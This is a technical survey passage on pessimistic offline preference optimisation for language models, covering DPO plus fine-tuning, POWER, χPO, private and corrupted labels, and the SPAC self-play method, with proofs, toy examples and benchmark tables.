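Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the extra term with three responses, a, b and c, which have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In the only comparison, a is preferred to b. A policy that gives a and c a probability of 0.5 each minimises the DPO loss. The fine-tuning term also favours a high probability for a, which leaves none for c.

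### What the exchange requires

The first step relies on a minimax theorem that places conditions on both the policy class and the reward class. The policy class must be convex, meaning that if it contains π₁ and π₂, it also contains the policy that chooses randomly between them for each response. The reward class must be compact and, in the simplest case, contain every average of two of its members. Liu and colleagues satisfy the policy condition by allowing every policy that produces only responses π_ref could produce, and they assume the reward condition. Linear rewards with bounded coefficients meet the reward condition. Networks of a fixed size generally meet neither condition, since the average of two networks' outputs may need a larger network.

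In practice, the policy class must satisfy both conditions, because the loss represents rewards through policies. Averaging two implicit rewards means taking the geometric mean of two policies and rescaling it. The class must also represent r* at the chosen β. With β = 1/√n and n = 170,000 comparisons, a reward gap of 1 requires log-ratios that differ by about 412.

Huang and colleagues show that DPO plus fine-tuning fails on their four-action problem, where the class contains only two policies. The safe action has the same probability under both policies, as does the useless action. If the data lack the rare actions, the DPO loss and the fine-tuning loss depend only on these two probabilities, so the policies tie for every η. Training may therefore return the wrong policy, whose loss at β = 0.2 is 0.28, the same as with plain DPO.

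If the original max–min problem allows all policies, it does not fail here. A policy must do well under both rewards, so the solution gives the two rare actions equal probability. At β = 0.2 the solution's true reward is 0.47, only 0.03 below the safe action's. After the max and min are exchanged, the policy only has to do well under one reward, and the data don't show which one.

Adding the averages of the two rewards to the class fixes the practical loss. The halfway reward gives 0.5 to every action except the useless one, and its policy takes the safe action 79% of the time. That policy has a lower fine-tuning loss than either of the original two and is also the max–min solution. A large network may approximate such intermediate policies, but the theorem does not bound the error when the network cannot represent them exactly.

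### POWER

The bound of Liu and colleagues grows with KL(π* ‖ π_ref), which can be large even when the data cover π* well, if the responses came from another model. Rashidinejad and Tian remove this dependence in a method called POWER. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for weighted entropy,

H_w(π) = −Σ w(y) · π(y) · log π(y),

averaged over prompts, with w(y) equal to one over the length of y in tokens. The adversary and the baseline stay as before. The same exchange then gives a loss with three differences from DPO plus fine-tuning: it divides each log-probability by the response's length, it adds a margin of 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l| to the comparison, and it doesn't use π_ref.

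If the reward class contains r* and all rewards are bounded, the suboptimality has the same form as before, with H_w(π*) in place of the divergence. This entropy is at most the logarithm of the product of the vocabulary size and the maximum length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of up to 1,000 tokens, that is 17.7, while ordinary entropy could reach about 10,800. But the guarantee applies to the max–min problem, so the convexity requirement also applies to the practical loss. In the four-action problem, POWER's policies for the two rewards also tie when the rare actions are missing.

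Rashidinejad and Tian test the method on two small problems with three responses each. In one, a bad response appears in a single comparison and happens to win, which has a probability of about 10%. DPO then gives the bad response as much weight as the best one and loses more than 0.15 in expected reward. With 1,000 comparisons, POWER finds the best policy in the class if η is above about 0.005. Its fine-tuning term averages over all preferred responses, so one lucky win has little influence.

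In the other problem, the starting policy already favours a good response, but that response appears in one comparison and loses. POWER and DPO plus fine-tuning both end up choosing uniformly among the three responses, which is more than 0.2 worse than the starting policy. The coverage guarantee does not prevent this decline, because the responses in the data were not sampled from the starting policy and cover it poorly.

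To limit this damage, the researchers add dynamic labels, which drift during training towards the policy's current predictions. For rarely compared pairs, the labels drift before the policy has moved far, so the policy stays near its starting point, but it still learns the recorded preferences for frequently compared pairs. The researchers prove this for a simple softmax policy, separately from POWER's guarantee.

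The experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and two prompt sets, with either existing responses or new ones from the starting model, labelled by a reward model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. SimPO, an earlier method, also normalises by length and omits π_ref, but has no fine-tuning term.

| Data | Start | DPO | DPO plus fine-tuning | SimPO | POWER | POWER, dynamic labels |
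|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, new | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, existing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, new | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

POWER with dynamic labels has the highest win rate in every row, but pessimism probably explains only part of the gain. SimPO has no such guarantee and fails the first three-response problem, yet it achieves more than half of POWER's improvement over DPO in three of the four rows. DPO plus fine-tuning has one but falls below DPO in three rows, although Liu and colleagues found consistent improvements when they trained two Zephyr chat models with it.

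### Several sources of preferences

Some applications use labels from more than one group. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise one group's KL-regularised reward while keeping a second group's expected reward above a threshold. To check this requirement, they use the same kind of confidence bound as Zhu and colleagues. If a policy's fitted reward for the second group exceeds the threshold by more than the bound, the policy meets the requirement with high probability.

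The threshold makes the free constant important again, because adding 1 to all of the second group's rewards changes no preference but could turn a failing policy into an acceptable one. So developers must either fix the zero point another way or require an improvement over π_ref instead, which is a different constraint.

Latham and Moharrami also assume more coverage than the single-policy results do. The reference policy must give every response a positive probability, and the feature differences must span every direction of the reward model. They warn that even full support can leave some directions with too little data for a useful bound. Both groups' true rewards must also be linear in the same known features, and fitting a linear layer on a frozen network does not show that they are.

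## Chi-squared regularisation and its guarantee

The loss that combines DPO with fine-tuning is as simple as DPO's, but its guarantee requires a convex class. Huang and colleagues avoid that requirement by replacing the KL penalty with one built on the χ²-divergence. They derive a new loss from it the way Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO's, and call the method χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO.

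### From a penalty to a loss

The change of measure bounds the error in a fitted reward's estimate of a policy's advantage over π_ref by √((C^π − 1) · E), where E is half the mean squared error in reward differences on response pairs sampled from π_ref. Since C^π − 1 equals 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref), the χ²-divergence measures how well accuracy on the data transfers to π. The KL divergence does not, because it can be small even when C^π is very large.

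To get a DPO-style loss from a new penalty, we need a formula that recovers the reward from the best policy. Write z for the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and consider any penalty of the form β · E_ref[f(z)] with f convex. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another changes the objective by nothing to first order. The quantity r(x, y) − β f′(z) is therefore the same for all responses to a prompt, which gives

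r(x, y) = β f′(z) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

For the KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives DPO's identity. For the χ²-divergence, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 and f′(z) = z − 1, so the reward is linear in the ratio z.

The ratio in the linear identity cannot fall below zero, so the identity fails when a response's reward is low enough that the best policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. In the four-action example with the wrong reward and β = 0.2, the best policy under a pure χ² penalty gives zero probability to both the good action and the useless one. Any fitted rewards below about 0.18 for these two actions would produce the same policy, so their rewards cannot be recovered from it.

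Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the KL divergence back. With f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z log z, the derivative is

φ(z) = z + log z.

Since log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, no finite reward can push a probability to zero. The KL part has no other role in the theory, and the guarantee is the same if its weight is any positive fraction of the χ² part's weight. Substituting the new identity into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the χPO loss for one comparison,

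−log σ( clip[ β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l) ] ),

where z_w and z_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. Apart from the clip, the only change from DPO is that z + log z replaces log z.

For ratios far below 1, the logarithmic term dominates and χPO behaves like DPO. Above 1, the linear term dominates, so a high ratio requires a much larger implicit reward than under DPO. If β = 0.1 and a response has a ratio of 1, increasing its implicit reward by 1 raises the ratio to about 22,000 under DPO but only to 8.8 under χPO.

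The same arithmetic limits every ratio in the best policy. Ratios average to 1 under π_ref, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and its φ is therefore at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so φ is at most 1 + R/β for every response. Since log z is positive when z exceeds 1, no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β, compared with a limit of e^(R/β) for DPO. With the KL penalty and β = 0.05, the overrated one-in-a-million response from the first section received almost all the probability. With the same fitted reward and β, its probability under χPO is about 18 in a million.

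### The assumptions and the theorem

The theorem assumes that π_ref generated both responses in each pair and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also makes two assumptions about the policy class Π:

- Policy realisability: Π contains the policy that maximises expected true reward minus β times the sum of the χ² and KL divergences from π_ref.
- Bounded implicit rewards: for every policy in Π, the implicit rewards βφ(z) of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V_max.

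Define B = V_max · e^(2R) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every comparator π* at once,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × ( B√C + βC + B²/β ),

where C is the comparator's coefficient C^π*. Choosing β = B/√C makes all three terms equal to B√C, which is the typical guarantee with its constant written out. The class need not be convex, and the method needs neither a confidence set nor an adversary.

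Realisability is no easier to satisfy than for DPO. The upper limit on ratios is much lower, but the KL term still lets them fall to about e^(−R/β), so a small β still requires extreme log-ratios.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from the learned policy's implicit reward, r̂ = βφ(π̂/π_ref). Minimising the χPO loss fits this reward to the labels by maximum likelihood, and realisability means that one candidate reward equals r* up to a per-prompt constant. The error E on pairs from π_ref is therefore of order B². The factor e^(2R) arises because the sigmoid flattens at large reward differences. V_max appears because the labels constrain only the clipped differences.

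Among all distributions, the learned policy π̂ also maximises its own expected implicit reward r̂ minus the mixed penalty, because the definition of r̂ makes the first-order condition hold at π̂ and the objective is concave. This holds whether or not r̂ is accurate.

Now split the suboptimality into three brackets, as in the analysis of DPO. The comparator's underestimate is at most √((C^π* − 1) · E), and the learned policy's overestimate is at most √((C^π̂ − 1) · E). The bracket between them is at most the comparator's penalty minus the learned policy's penalty. The learned policy's penalty is at least β(C^π̂ − 1)/2, so its two contributions add up to at most

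√((C^π̂ − 1) · E) − β(C^π̂ − 1)/2 ≤ E/(2β).

The left side is a quadratic in √(C^π̂ − 1) with maximum E/(2β), which doesn't depend on the learned policy's coverage. For example, with E = 0.0001 and β = 0.05, a policy with a coefficient of a million could be overestimated by 10, but its χ² penalty is about 25,000. Once the penalty is subtracted, no policy can gain more than 0.001 from overestimation. For a policy that always writes a one-in-a-million response, a KL penalty would be only 0.69, which would leave most of the overestimate in place.

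The remaining penalty depends on the comparator, whose KL divergence is at most twice its χ²-divergence, so the penalty is at most 1.5β(C^π* − 1). Adding the terms and choosing the best β gives a suboptimality of at most about 2.7 · √((C^π* − 1) · E).

### The four-action example again

In the four-action problem with n = 10 and β = 0.2, DPO takes the bad action 53% of the time if it selects the wrong reward, and loses 0.28 against the safe action. With the same wrong reward, χPO takes the bad action 15.5% of the time and loses 0.135. It also raises the probability of the safe action from 50% to 70%, whereas DPO lowers it.

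| β | Safe action | Bad action | Useless action | χPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.000 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 | 0.723 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.136 |
| 0.15 | 0.726 | 0.191 | 0.074 | 0.128 |
| 0.2 | 0.696 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.614 | 0.100 | 0.254 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.548 | 0.069 | 0.340 | 0.183 |

Comparing the methods at the same β overstates χPO's advantage, since its penalty is stronger. With ten comparisons, DPO's loss at its best β was about 0.16, so χPO's advantage is small. The advantage grows with the amount of data. With n = 1,000, DPO's lowest loss is about 0.030, at β = 0.145, while χPO's loss is about 0.003 at β = 0.05. The bad action's reference probability is then 1/2,000, and χPO can use a small β without raising the action's probability much above ten times that.

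### Does the bound on implicit rewards assume too much?

The second assumption looks suspicious because it implies all-policy concentrability, which χPO was meant to avoid requiring. If implicit rewards vary by at most V_max, the argument used above for the best policy shows that every policy in Π has a density ratio of at most 1 + V_max/β.

Huang and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the bound has no statistical downside. The policy that realisability requires has ratios of at most 1 + R/β, so removing every policy that violates the bound with V_max = 2R never removes that policy. A policy class built from rewards between 0 and R satisfies the bound automatically.

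DPO cannot do the same, because its target can have ratios as high as e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the upper limit on the ratio is 21 for χPO and about 485 million for DPO. Any policy class that contains DPO's target may therefore have very poor all-policy coverage, and raising β enough to avoid this makes the bias too large.

The theorem also gives a stronger guarantee than a direct argument from all-policy coverage would. Substituting a coverage coefficient of V_max/β into the crude analysis gives an error of order βC + 1/√(βn), ignoring other factors. With the best β, the error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/3) instead of the theorem's n^(−1/2), so reaching an error of 0.01 would take about a million comparisons instead of 10,000.

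This settles the statistical question but doesn't show that a trained network satisfies the assumption. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers can measure V_max and control it, for instance by clipping. But the clip in the loss applies only to pairs in the dataset, and nobody can check 10^470 responses. The loss also does little to stop probability from moving to responses outside the data. When both responses in a pair become much less likely, as often happens in DPO training, both ratios are far below 1 and φ nearly equals the logarithm. At a ratio of 0.01, φ is −4.595 and the logarithm is −4.605. In that range χPO's loss is nearly the same as DPO's, so the protection has to come from the limits on the policy class.

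Huang and colleagues' alternative, χ²-RLHF, removes V_max from the guarantee. It fits an explicit reward, then maximises that reward minus a penalty on the average of π/(π_ref + ηπ) under π, where η is a small constant. This smoothed ratio cannot exceed 1/η, so a single extreme response has limited influence. However, the reward class must contain r*, the policy class must contain the optimum of the new objective, and training again requires reinforcement learning. The method also needs a set of unlabelled prompts, which adds an error that shrinks as the set grows.

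### Choosing β without knowing the coverage

The best β is B/√C, which depends on how well the data cover the comparator. Developers don't know which policy is the best comparator, let alone its coefficient C. Setting β = B doesn't require knowing either, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C. When C = 100, the bound is ten times larger than with the best β, and reducing it to the same value takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

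When the policy class comes from a class of bounded rewards, one value of β, tuned to the comparator with the strongest guarantee, achieves the √C bound for every comparator at once. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find this value from data, since it depends on the true reward and coverage of every policy.

Held-out comparisons may also be a poor guide. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models with DPO and tracked both the loss on held-out pairs and the win rate of generated answers. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to come with higher win rates. This experiment concerned when to stop DPO, not how to set β in χPO, but both choices require an estimate of how good the policy's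 own responses are.

### What the exponential factor costs

The factor e^(2R) in the error becomes e^(4R) in the number of comparisons needed. The table shows the effect for the policy with C = 3.06 from the section on coverage. It uses the same logarithm of 16.8, an allowed error of 1% of R, and V_max = 2R, with the remaining constant set to 1.

| R | How often the best response beats the worst | e^(4R) | Comparisons needed |
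|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 112 million |
| 2 | 88% | 2,981 | 6.1 billion |
| 3 | 95% | 163,000 | 335 billion |
| 5 | 99.3% | 485 million | 1,000 trillion |

Even the mildest case is far beyond the 33,000 prompts of the InstructGPT comparison set.

Some of the exponent probably comes from the analysis rather than the problem. For another method, Barla and colleagues prove a bound on the number of comparisons that grows only as e^R, a factor of 148 at R = 5. But their bound also grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, so it applies only to small finite problems.

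### Tests on language models

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates below are percentages against a fixed baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
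| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's standard setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO was well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that it is more robust to bad settings. DPO degraded with longer training and collapsed when β was ten times smaller, while χPO still won about half of its comparisons. χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy for the same β.

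χPO was not immune to long training, since it lost more than eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. It did slightly better after four epochs with the weaker penalty, which is not what one would expect if the decline came from overoptimisation alone. The experiment is small, and the model was already tiny by the standards of the time. In the version published at ICLR 2025, Huang and colleagues describe χPO as a "theoretical algorithm".

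### Responses from other models

Barla and colleagues later ran χPO on larger models as a baseline for their method, PEPO. PEPO divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. When generating text, it favours responses that have reasonable probability under all the policies. Unlike χPO, it does not use the density ratio to π_ref as a measure of uncertainty.

The researchers trained two models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each beat its starting point on AlpacaEval 2. The figures are percentages from each method's best epoch.

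| Starting model | DPO plus fine-tuning | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.7 | 70.7 | 76.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 72.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |

χPO clearly works at this scale, and on Mistral it is well ahead of DPO plus fine-tuning. Barla and colleagues attribute its deficit against PEPO to the origin of the data. UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, so the assumption that π_ref generated the data is false and χPO's guarantee doesn't apply. The correct penalty would use the probabilities of the models that wrote the responses, which developers of proprietary systems don't publish.

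χPO can fail when π_ref differs from the data distribution, as a test with three actions shows. The middle action has an average reward of 1.5 and the others have 1. The middle action makes up 93% of the data, but π_ref takes it only once in 4,000 times. At β = 0.001, χPO fails because it treats the middle action as the most uncertain, even though it has the most data. More labels would not help, because even with exact rewards the ratio π/π_ref for the middle action can only reach about 495, which means χPO would take it about 12% of the time. With π_ref set equal to the data distribution, χPO and PEPO both outperformed DPO.

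Unlike the three-action problem, the experiments on language models do not isolate the mismatch, because PEPO also combines several policies when it generates text. This could improve the answers regardless of where the data came from. A comparison on responses from the starting models would separate the two explanations.

### Private and corrupted labels

Labels can also differ from the labellers' real preferences. Some may come from careless or malicious people, and others may be randomised to protect privacy. In randomised response, a device reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. With ε = 1, the reported label is true 73% of the time, so it reveals little about any one person.

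Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, adapt χPO to both problems. Let p be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to one of the two responses winning, and let s be +1 if the received label says that it won and −1 otherwise. Their loss for the pair is

( 2p − 1 − c · s )², where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Random flipping shrinks the average of s by a factor of c, so multiplying by c restores the correct average. The squared error also limits the effect of a false label. Without privacy, the squared error in the predicted probability is at most 1, while DPO's logarithmic loss is unbounded.

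Privacy multiplies the statistical error by c. At ε = 1, c is 2.16, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons. If an arbitrary source also replaces a fraction α of the labels, the bound has an additional term that no amount of data removes. This term is larger when the false labels enter after the privacy step than before it, because the correction by c then amplifies them too.

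Weng, He and Zhou (2026) reanalysed the same method in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* and found much smaller corruption terms. The numbers in brackets are for α = 0.01 and ε = 1.

| When false labels enter | Zhou and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the privacy step | √α (0.10) | α (0.01) |
| After the privacy step | √(cα) (0.15) | cα (0.02) |

A factor of (V_max/R) · e^(2R) · √C multiplies every entry. For R = 1, V_max = 2 and C = 3.06, this factor is about 26. If 1% of labels are false before the privacy step, the error term is therefore 2.6 under the old bound and 0.26 under the new one. Rewards here run from 0 to 1, so the old bound guarantees nothing and the new one is informative but weak. Weng and colleagues show that the dependence on α and c is the best possible, apart from this factor.

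Privacy alone does not require the squared loss. The ordinary logarithmic loss achieves the same factor of c if it uses the probability of the reported label, accounting for the chance that the label was flipped. Whether this loss has any guarantee against arbitrary false labels is an open problem.

Zhou and colleagues also consider a trusted developer who sees the true labels but must release a policy that reveals little about any single prompt, response pair or label. The developer can do this by drawing the policy at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as total squared loss rises. This reduces the factor c to 1 + 1/√ε, which is about 4 instead of 20 at ε = 0.1. But the method would have to evaluate every policy in the class, so Zhou and colleagues offer it as a benchmark for future algorithms. They extend all of these bounds to an iterative version of χPO for preferences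 that do not come from a reward.

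## Self-play against an adversarial critic

DPO plus fine-tuning and χPO avoid searching for a worst-case reward. Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC), a method from Ji and colleagues, keeps the search but spreads it over several rounds of training. In each round, a critic first finds a reward that fits the comparisons but under which the current policy scores poorly. The policy then shifts towards responses that score well under that reward. In the practical version, a single network serves as both critic and policy, hence "self-play".

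### A leader and a follower

The underlying problem is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy π moves first. The critic responds with the reward f, from a class F, that minimises

J_f(π) − J_f(π_ref) + λ · L(f).

Here J_f(π) is the expected reward of π under f, and L(f) is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. The policy maximises its lead over π_ref, J_f(π) − J_f(π_ref), after the critic has responded with its choice of f. A larger λ penalises the critic more for choosing an f that contradicts the labels. Apart from lacking a KL penalty, this is close to the max–min problem from which Liu and colleagues derived DPO plus fine-tuning.

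The design comes from offline reinforcement learning with numerical rewards. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) values each policy at the starting state by the lowest estimate from any value function consistent with the data. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a leader–follower game and measures value relative to the policy that collected the data.

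This is pessimism on average, in that the critic's reward has to underestimate the policy's overall lead but may overrate particular responses. The alternative is a separate lower bound for each response. In the four-action problem, if the data lack the rare actions, the lowest plausible reward is 0.5 for the safe action and 0 for each of the others. These lower bounds give a value of 0 to a policy that takes the good and bad actions equally often, whereas pessimism on average gives it its true value of 0.5.

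Ji and colleagues classify the earlier methods of Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues as pessimistic about every response. This seems wrong, since both methods judge a policy by its lowest average reward across a confidence set of plausible reward functions. SPAC differs from them mainly in its computation. It replaces the confidence set with a penalty, and in each round it needs a worst-case reward function only for the current policy.

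### The version with a separate critic

The theoretical version, SPAC-T, starts from a policy π₁ and runs for T rounds. A constant η limits how far the policy moves in each round. Round t has two steps:

1. Draw a response from π_t for every prompt in the dataset, and take a baseline response from π_ref. Find the reward f_t in F that minimises the average of f(own response) − f(baseline response), plus λ · L(f).
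2. Multiply the probability of every response by exp(f_t(x, y)/η) and rescale, so that π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(f_t(x, y)/η).

The output is a mixture, which picks one of the T policies at random and responds with it.

Unlike DPO plus fine-tuning, SPAC-T doesn't need a convex reward class. For each fixed reward, the critic's objective is linear in π, so its minimum over the reward class F is concave in π even when F isn't convex. The critic's reward f_t gives an uphill direction, and small steps in that direction approach the maximum.

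The table shows SPAC-T on the four-action problem with n = 10 and η = 0.2. The data lack the rare actions, and ties between the two candidate rewards go to the wrong one.

| Policy | Safe | Good | Bad | Useless | Loss against the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ = π_ref | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| π₂ | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| π₃ | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
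| π₄ | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The second policy, which is the one DPO returned, takes the bad action so often that the critic switches to the other reward, under which the bad action is worthless. The next update raises the good action by as much as the first raised the bad action, which cancels the error. After that the policies alternate, and over many rounds the mixture loses about 0.14. Smaller steps reduce these swings, and the long-run loss falls to 0.02 at η = 1 and 0.004 at η = 5, although the policy then takes longer to abandon the useless action.

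### Removing the critic network

SPAC-T needs a reward model as well as a policy, and a language model can't carry out the exponential update exactly. Training two networks at different speeds can also be unstable. To avoid these problems, Ji and colleagues use the rearrangement that gave DPO. Taking logarithms in the policy update gives

f_t(x, y) = η log[ π_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] + η log Z_t(x),

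where Z_t(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Both parts of the critic's objective compare responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. One can then search for the next policy instead of for f_t. A round of SPAC has three steps:

1. Generate a response y from π_t for each prompt. Nobody labels it.
2. Take a baseline response y′ from the dataset.
3. Let π_{t+1} be the policy in Π that minimises the average of

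η log[ π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ] − η log[ π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x) ] − λ log σ( η log[ π(y_w|x)/π_t(y_w|x) ] − η log[ π(y_l|x)/π_t(y_l|x) ] ).

The minimiser is the updated policy, so no separate policy step is needed. The λ term is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy and η in place of β. The other two terms make the policy's own response less probable and the baseline response more probable.

The pseudocode uses the preferred response y_w as the baseline, and the proof treats y_w as an ordinary draw from π_ref. But preferred responses are better than average. If responses from π_ref have rewards of 0 and 1 equally often, the preferred ones have an average reward of 0.62 rather than 0.5. Ji and colleagues instead averaged the log-ratios of y_w and y_l in their experiment, which removes the bias if both responses were drawn from π_ref.

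### Between DPO and SPIN

As λ goes to infinity, the labels alone determine the critic's reward, and one round of SPAC reduces to DPO. Further rounds on the same data would apply the same fitted reward again. With an unrestricted policy class, T rounds would be equivalent to DPO with β = η/T.

As λ approaches zero, the labels no longer have any effect and SPAC becomes SPIN, a self-play method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own responses. In this limit, SPAC imitates the baseline responses. Similarly, the method of Cheng and colleagues imitates the policy that collected the data when the critic gives no weight to the recorded rewards.

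### Assumptions and theorem

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Realisability: F contains r*, and every reward in F lies between −R and R.
- Coverage: the coefficient C_q is finite, where C_q² is the largest value, over all f in F, of E[ D_f(y, y′)² ] / E_data[ D_f(y, y′)² ].

D_f(y, y′) is the error of f in the reward difference between y and y′. In the numerator, y comes from the comparator π* and y′ from π_ref. In the denominator, both come from π_ref.

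C_q resembles the reward-class coefficient C_r of Zhan and colleagues, but its numerator, like its denominator, averages the squared error. In the example where reward depends on the number of citations, C_q² is 15.6 and C_r² is 15.1. The difference can be much larger. For the earlier policy, whose largest density ratio is 1,000 but whose C^π is only about 2, C_q² is about 500 if F can express an error on the one overrepresented response alone. The proof uses only the average error, so C_r could replace C_q.

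Let c_KL be KL(π* ‖ π₁), and let κ be one over the smallest slope of the sigmoid on the range of possible reward differences. With well-chosen λ and η, the suboptimality of the mixture is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

constant × [ (κ · C_q + R) · √( log(|Π|/δ)/n ) + R · √( c_KL/T ) ].

The first term is the statistical error and the second is the error from stopping after T rounds. For the second to shrink as fast as the first, T has to grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Ji and colleagues take π* to be the best policy, but the proof never uses its optimality, so the result holds for any comparator. They also compute κ for reward differences of up to R, but these can reach 2R, so at R = 1, κ should be about 9.5 rather than 5.1.

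### The proof in four parts

Write A(π) for the true lead of π over π_ref, and A_t(π) for its lead under f_t. The suboptimality of π_t is then

J(π*) − J(π_t) = [ A(π*) − A_t(π*) ] + [ A_t(π*) − A_t(π_t) ] + A_t(π_t) − A(π_t).

The last two parts sum to the overestimate of the current policy's lead. The critic chose f_t when r* was also available, so A_t(π_t) + λL(f_t) is at most A(π_t) + λL(r*), up to sampling error. If f_t fits the labels worse than r* by g = L(f_t) − L(r*), it must therefore underestimate that lead by at least λg, up to the same error.

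The first part is the underestimate of the comparator, which is at most C_q times the root mean squared error of f_t on the data. That squared error is at most of order κ² · [ g + log(|F|/δ)/n ]. Ignoring constants, the underestimate is then at most

κ²C_q²/λ + λg + λ · log(|F|/δ)/n.

The λg here cancels the −λg from the overestimate. Choosing λ = κC_q · √( n/log(|F|/δ) ) makes the other two terms equal and gives the statistical error in the theorem.

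The printed proof has two errors here. It omits the factor κ² in front of g, so its recommended λ is too small by that factor. One lemma states that every reward in F is close to r* on the data, which is false if F contains a bad reward. The argument holds with a later lemma in the same appendix, which includes g.

The second part is the shortfall of π_t against π* under f_t. By the formula for f_t, the average of f_t under π* is η times the decrease in KL(π* ‖ π_t) from one round to the next, plus the prompt term. So whenever π* scores much better than π_t, the update moves the policy closer to π*. This can happen only so often, because the divergence starts at c_KL and cannot fall below zero. Summing over the rounds gives an average shortfall of at most ηc_KL/T + R²/(2η), or R√(2c_KL/T) with the best η.

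This term shrinks slowly as the number of rounds grows. If π* always gives a response that π_ref gives 1% of the time, c_KL is log 100, or about 4.6. After three rounds, the bound on the shortfall is still about 1.75R, and the largest possible shortfall is 2R. Reducing the bound to 0.1R takes about 920 rounds.

### Must the true reward be realisable at every round?

In SPAC-T, F is a fixed class of rewards, and it is standard to assume that it contains r*. In SPAC, F consists of the rewards η log(π/π_t) for policies π in Π, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so it changes with π_t. It contains r* at round t only if Π contains the policy proportional to π_t · exp(r*/η). The theorem therefore requires realisability at every round, although Ji and colleagues state the assumption once, for a single F.

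For example, suppose two responses differ in reward by 1, η = 1, and no policy in Π raises the log-odds of the better response by more than 3 above π_ref. If the critic selects r* in each of the first three rounds, the log-odds rise by 3. In the fourth round, r* corresponds to a total rise of 4, which no policy in Π reaches. DPO with β = 1 would be correctly specified on the same class.

The bound on the rewards is also a problem. It prevents any policy in Π from differing from π_t by more than 2R/η in log-odds, yet Π must contain the policies from all the other rounds, which can be much further away. The bound is still necessary, because a newly generated response almost never appears among the labelled pairs. Without the bound, a flexible network can reduce the loss without limit by pushing that response's probability towards zero.

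Log-linear policies with unlimited coefficients avoid the realisability problem. Adding a linear reward to a linear log-probability gives another linear log-probability, so the class contains every updated policy, but this is not guaranteed for networks of fixed size.

If F stays fixed instead, the class of policies grows. Each π_t results from t − 1 updates with |F| possibilities each, so the logarithm of the number of possible policies is proportional to T. Linear classes largely avoid this growth. Xie and colleagues encountered it in multi-step problems, where their best choice of T was of order n^(2/5) and the error shrank only like n^(−1/5).

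SPAC's theorem has no such growth because its proof assumes the prompts are a fresh sample in every round, even though π_t was already trained on them. Accounting for all the possible policies would add an error of order R√(T/n) for SPAC-T. Choosing T to balance this error against the 1/√T term gives a rate of n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). Using new prompts in every round would solve the problem, and they would not need labels.

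### Choosing λ and a final policy

The best λ depends on C_q, which is unknown. Choosing λ without knowing C_q makes the error grow with C_q² instead of C_q, and much the same happens with β in χPO.

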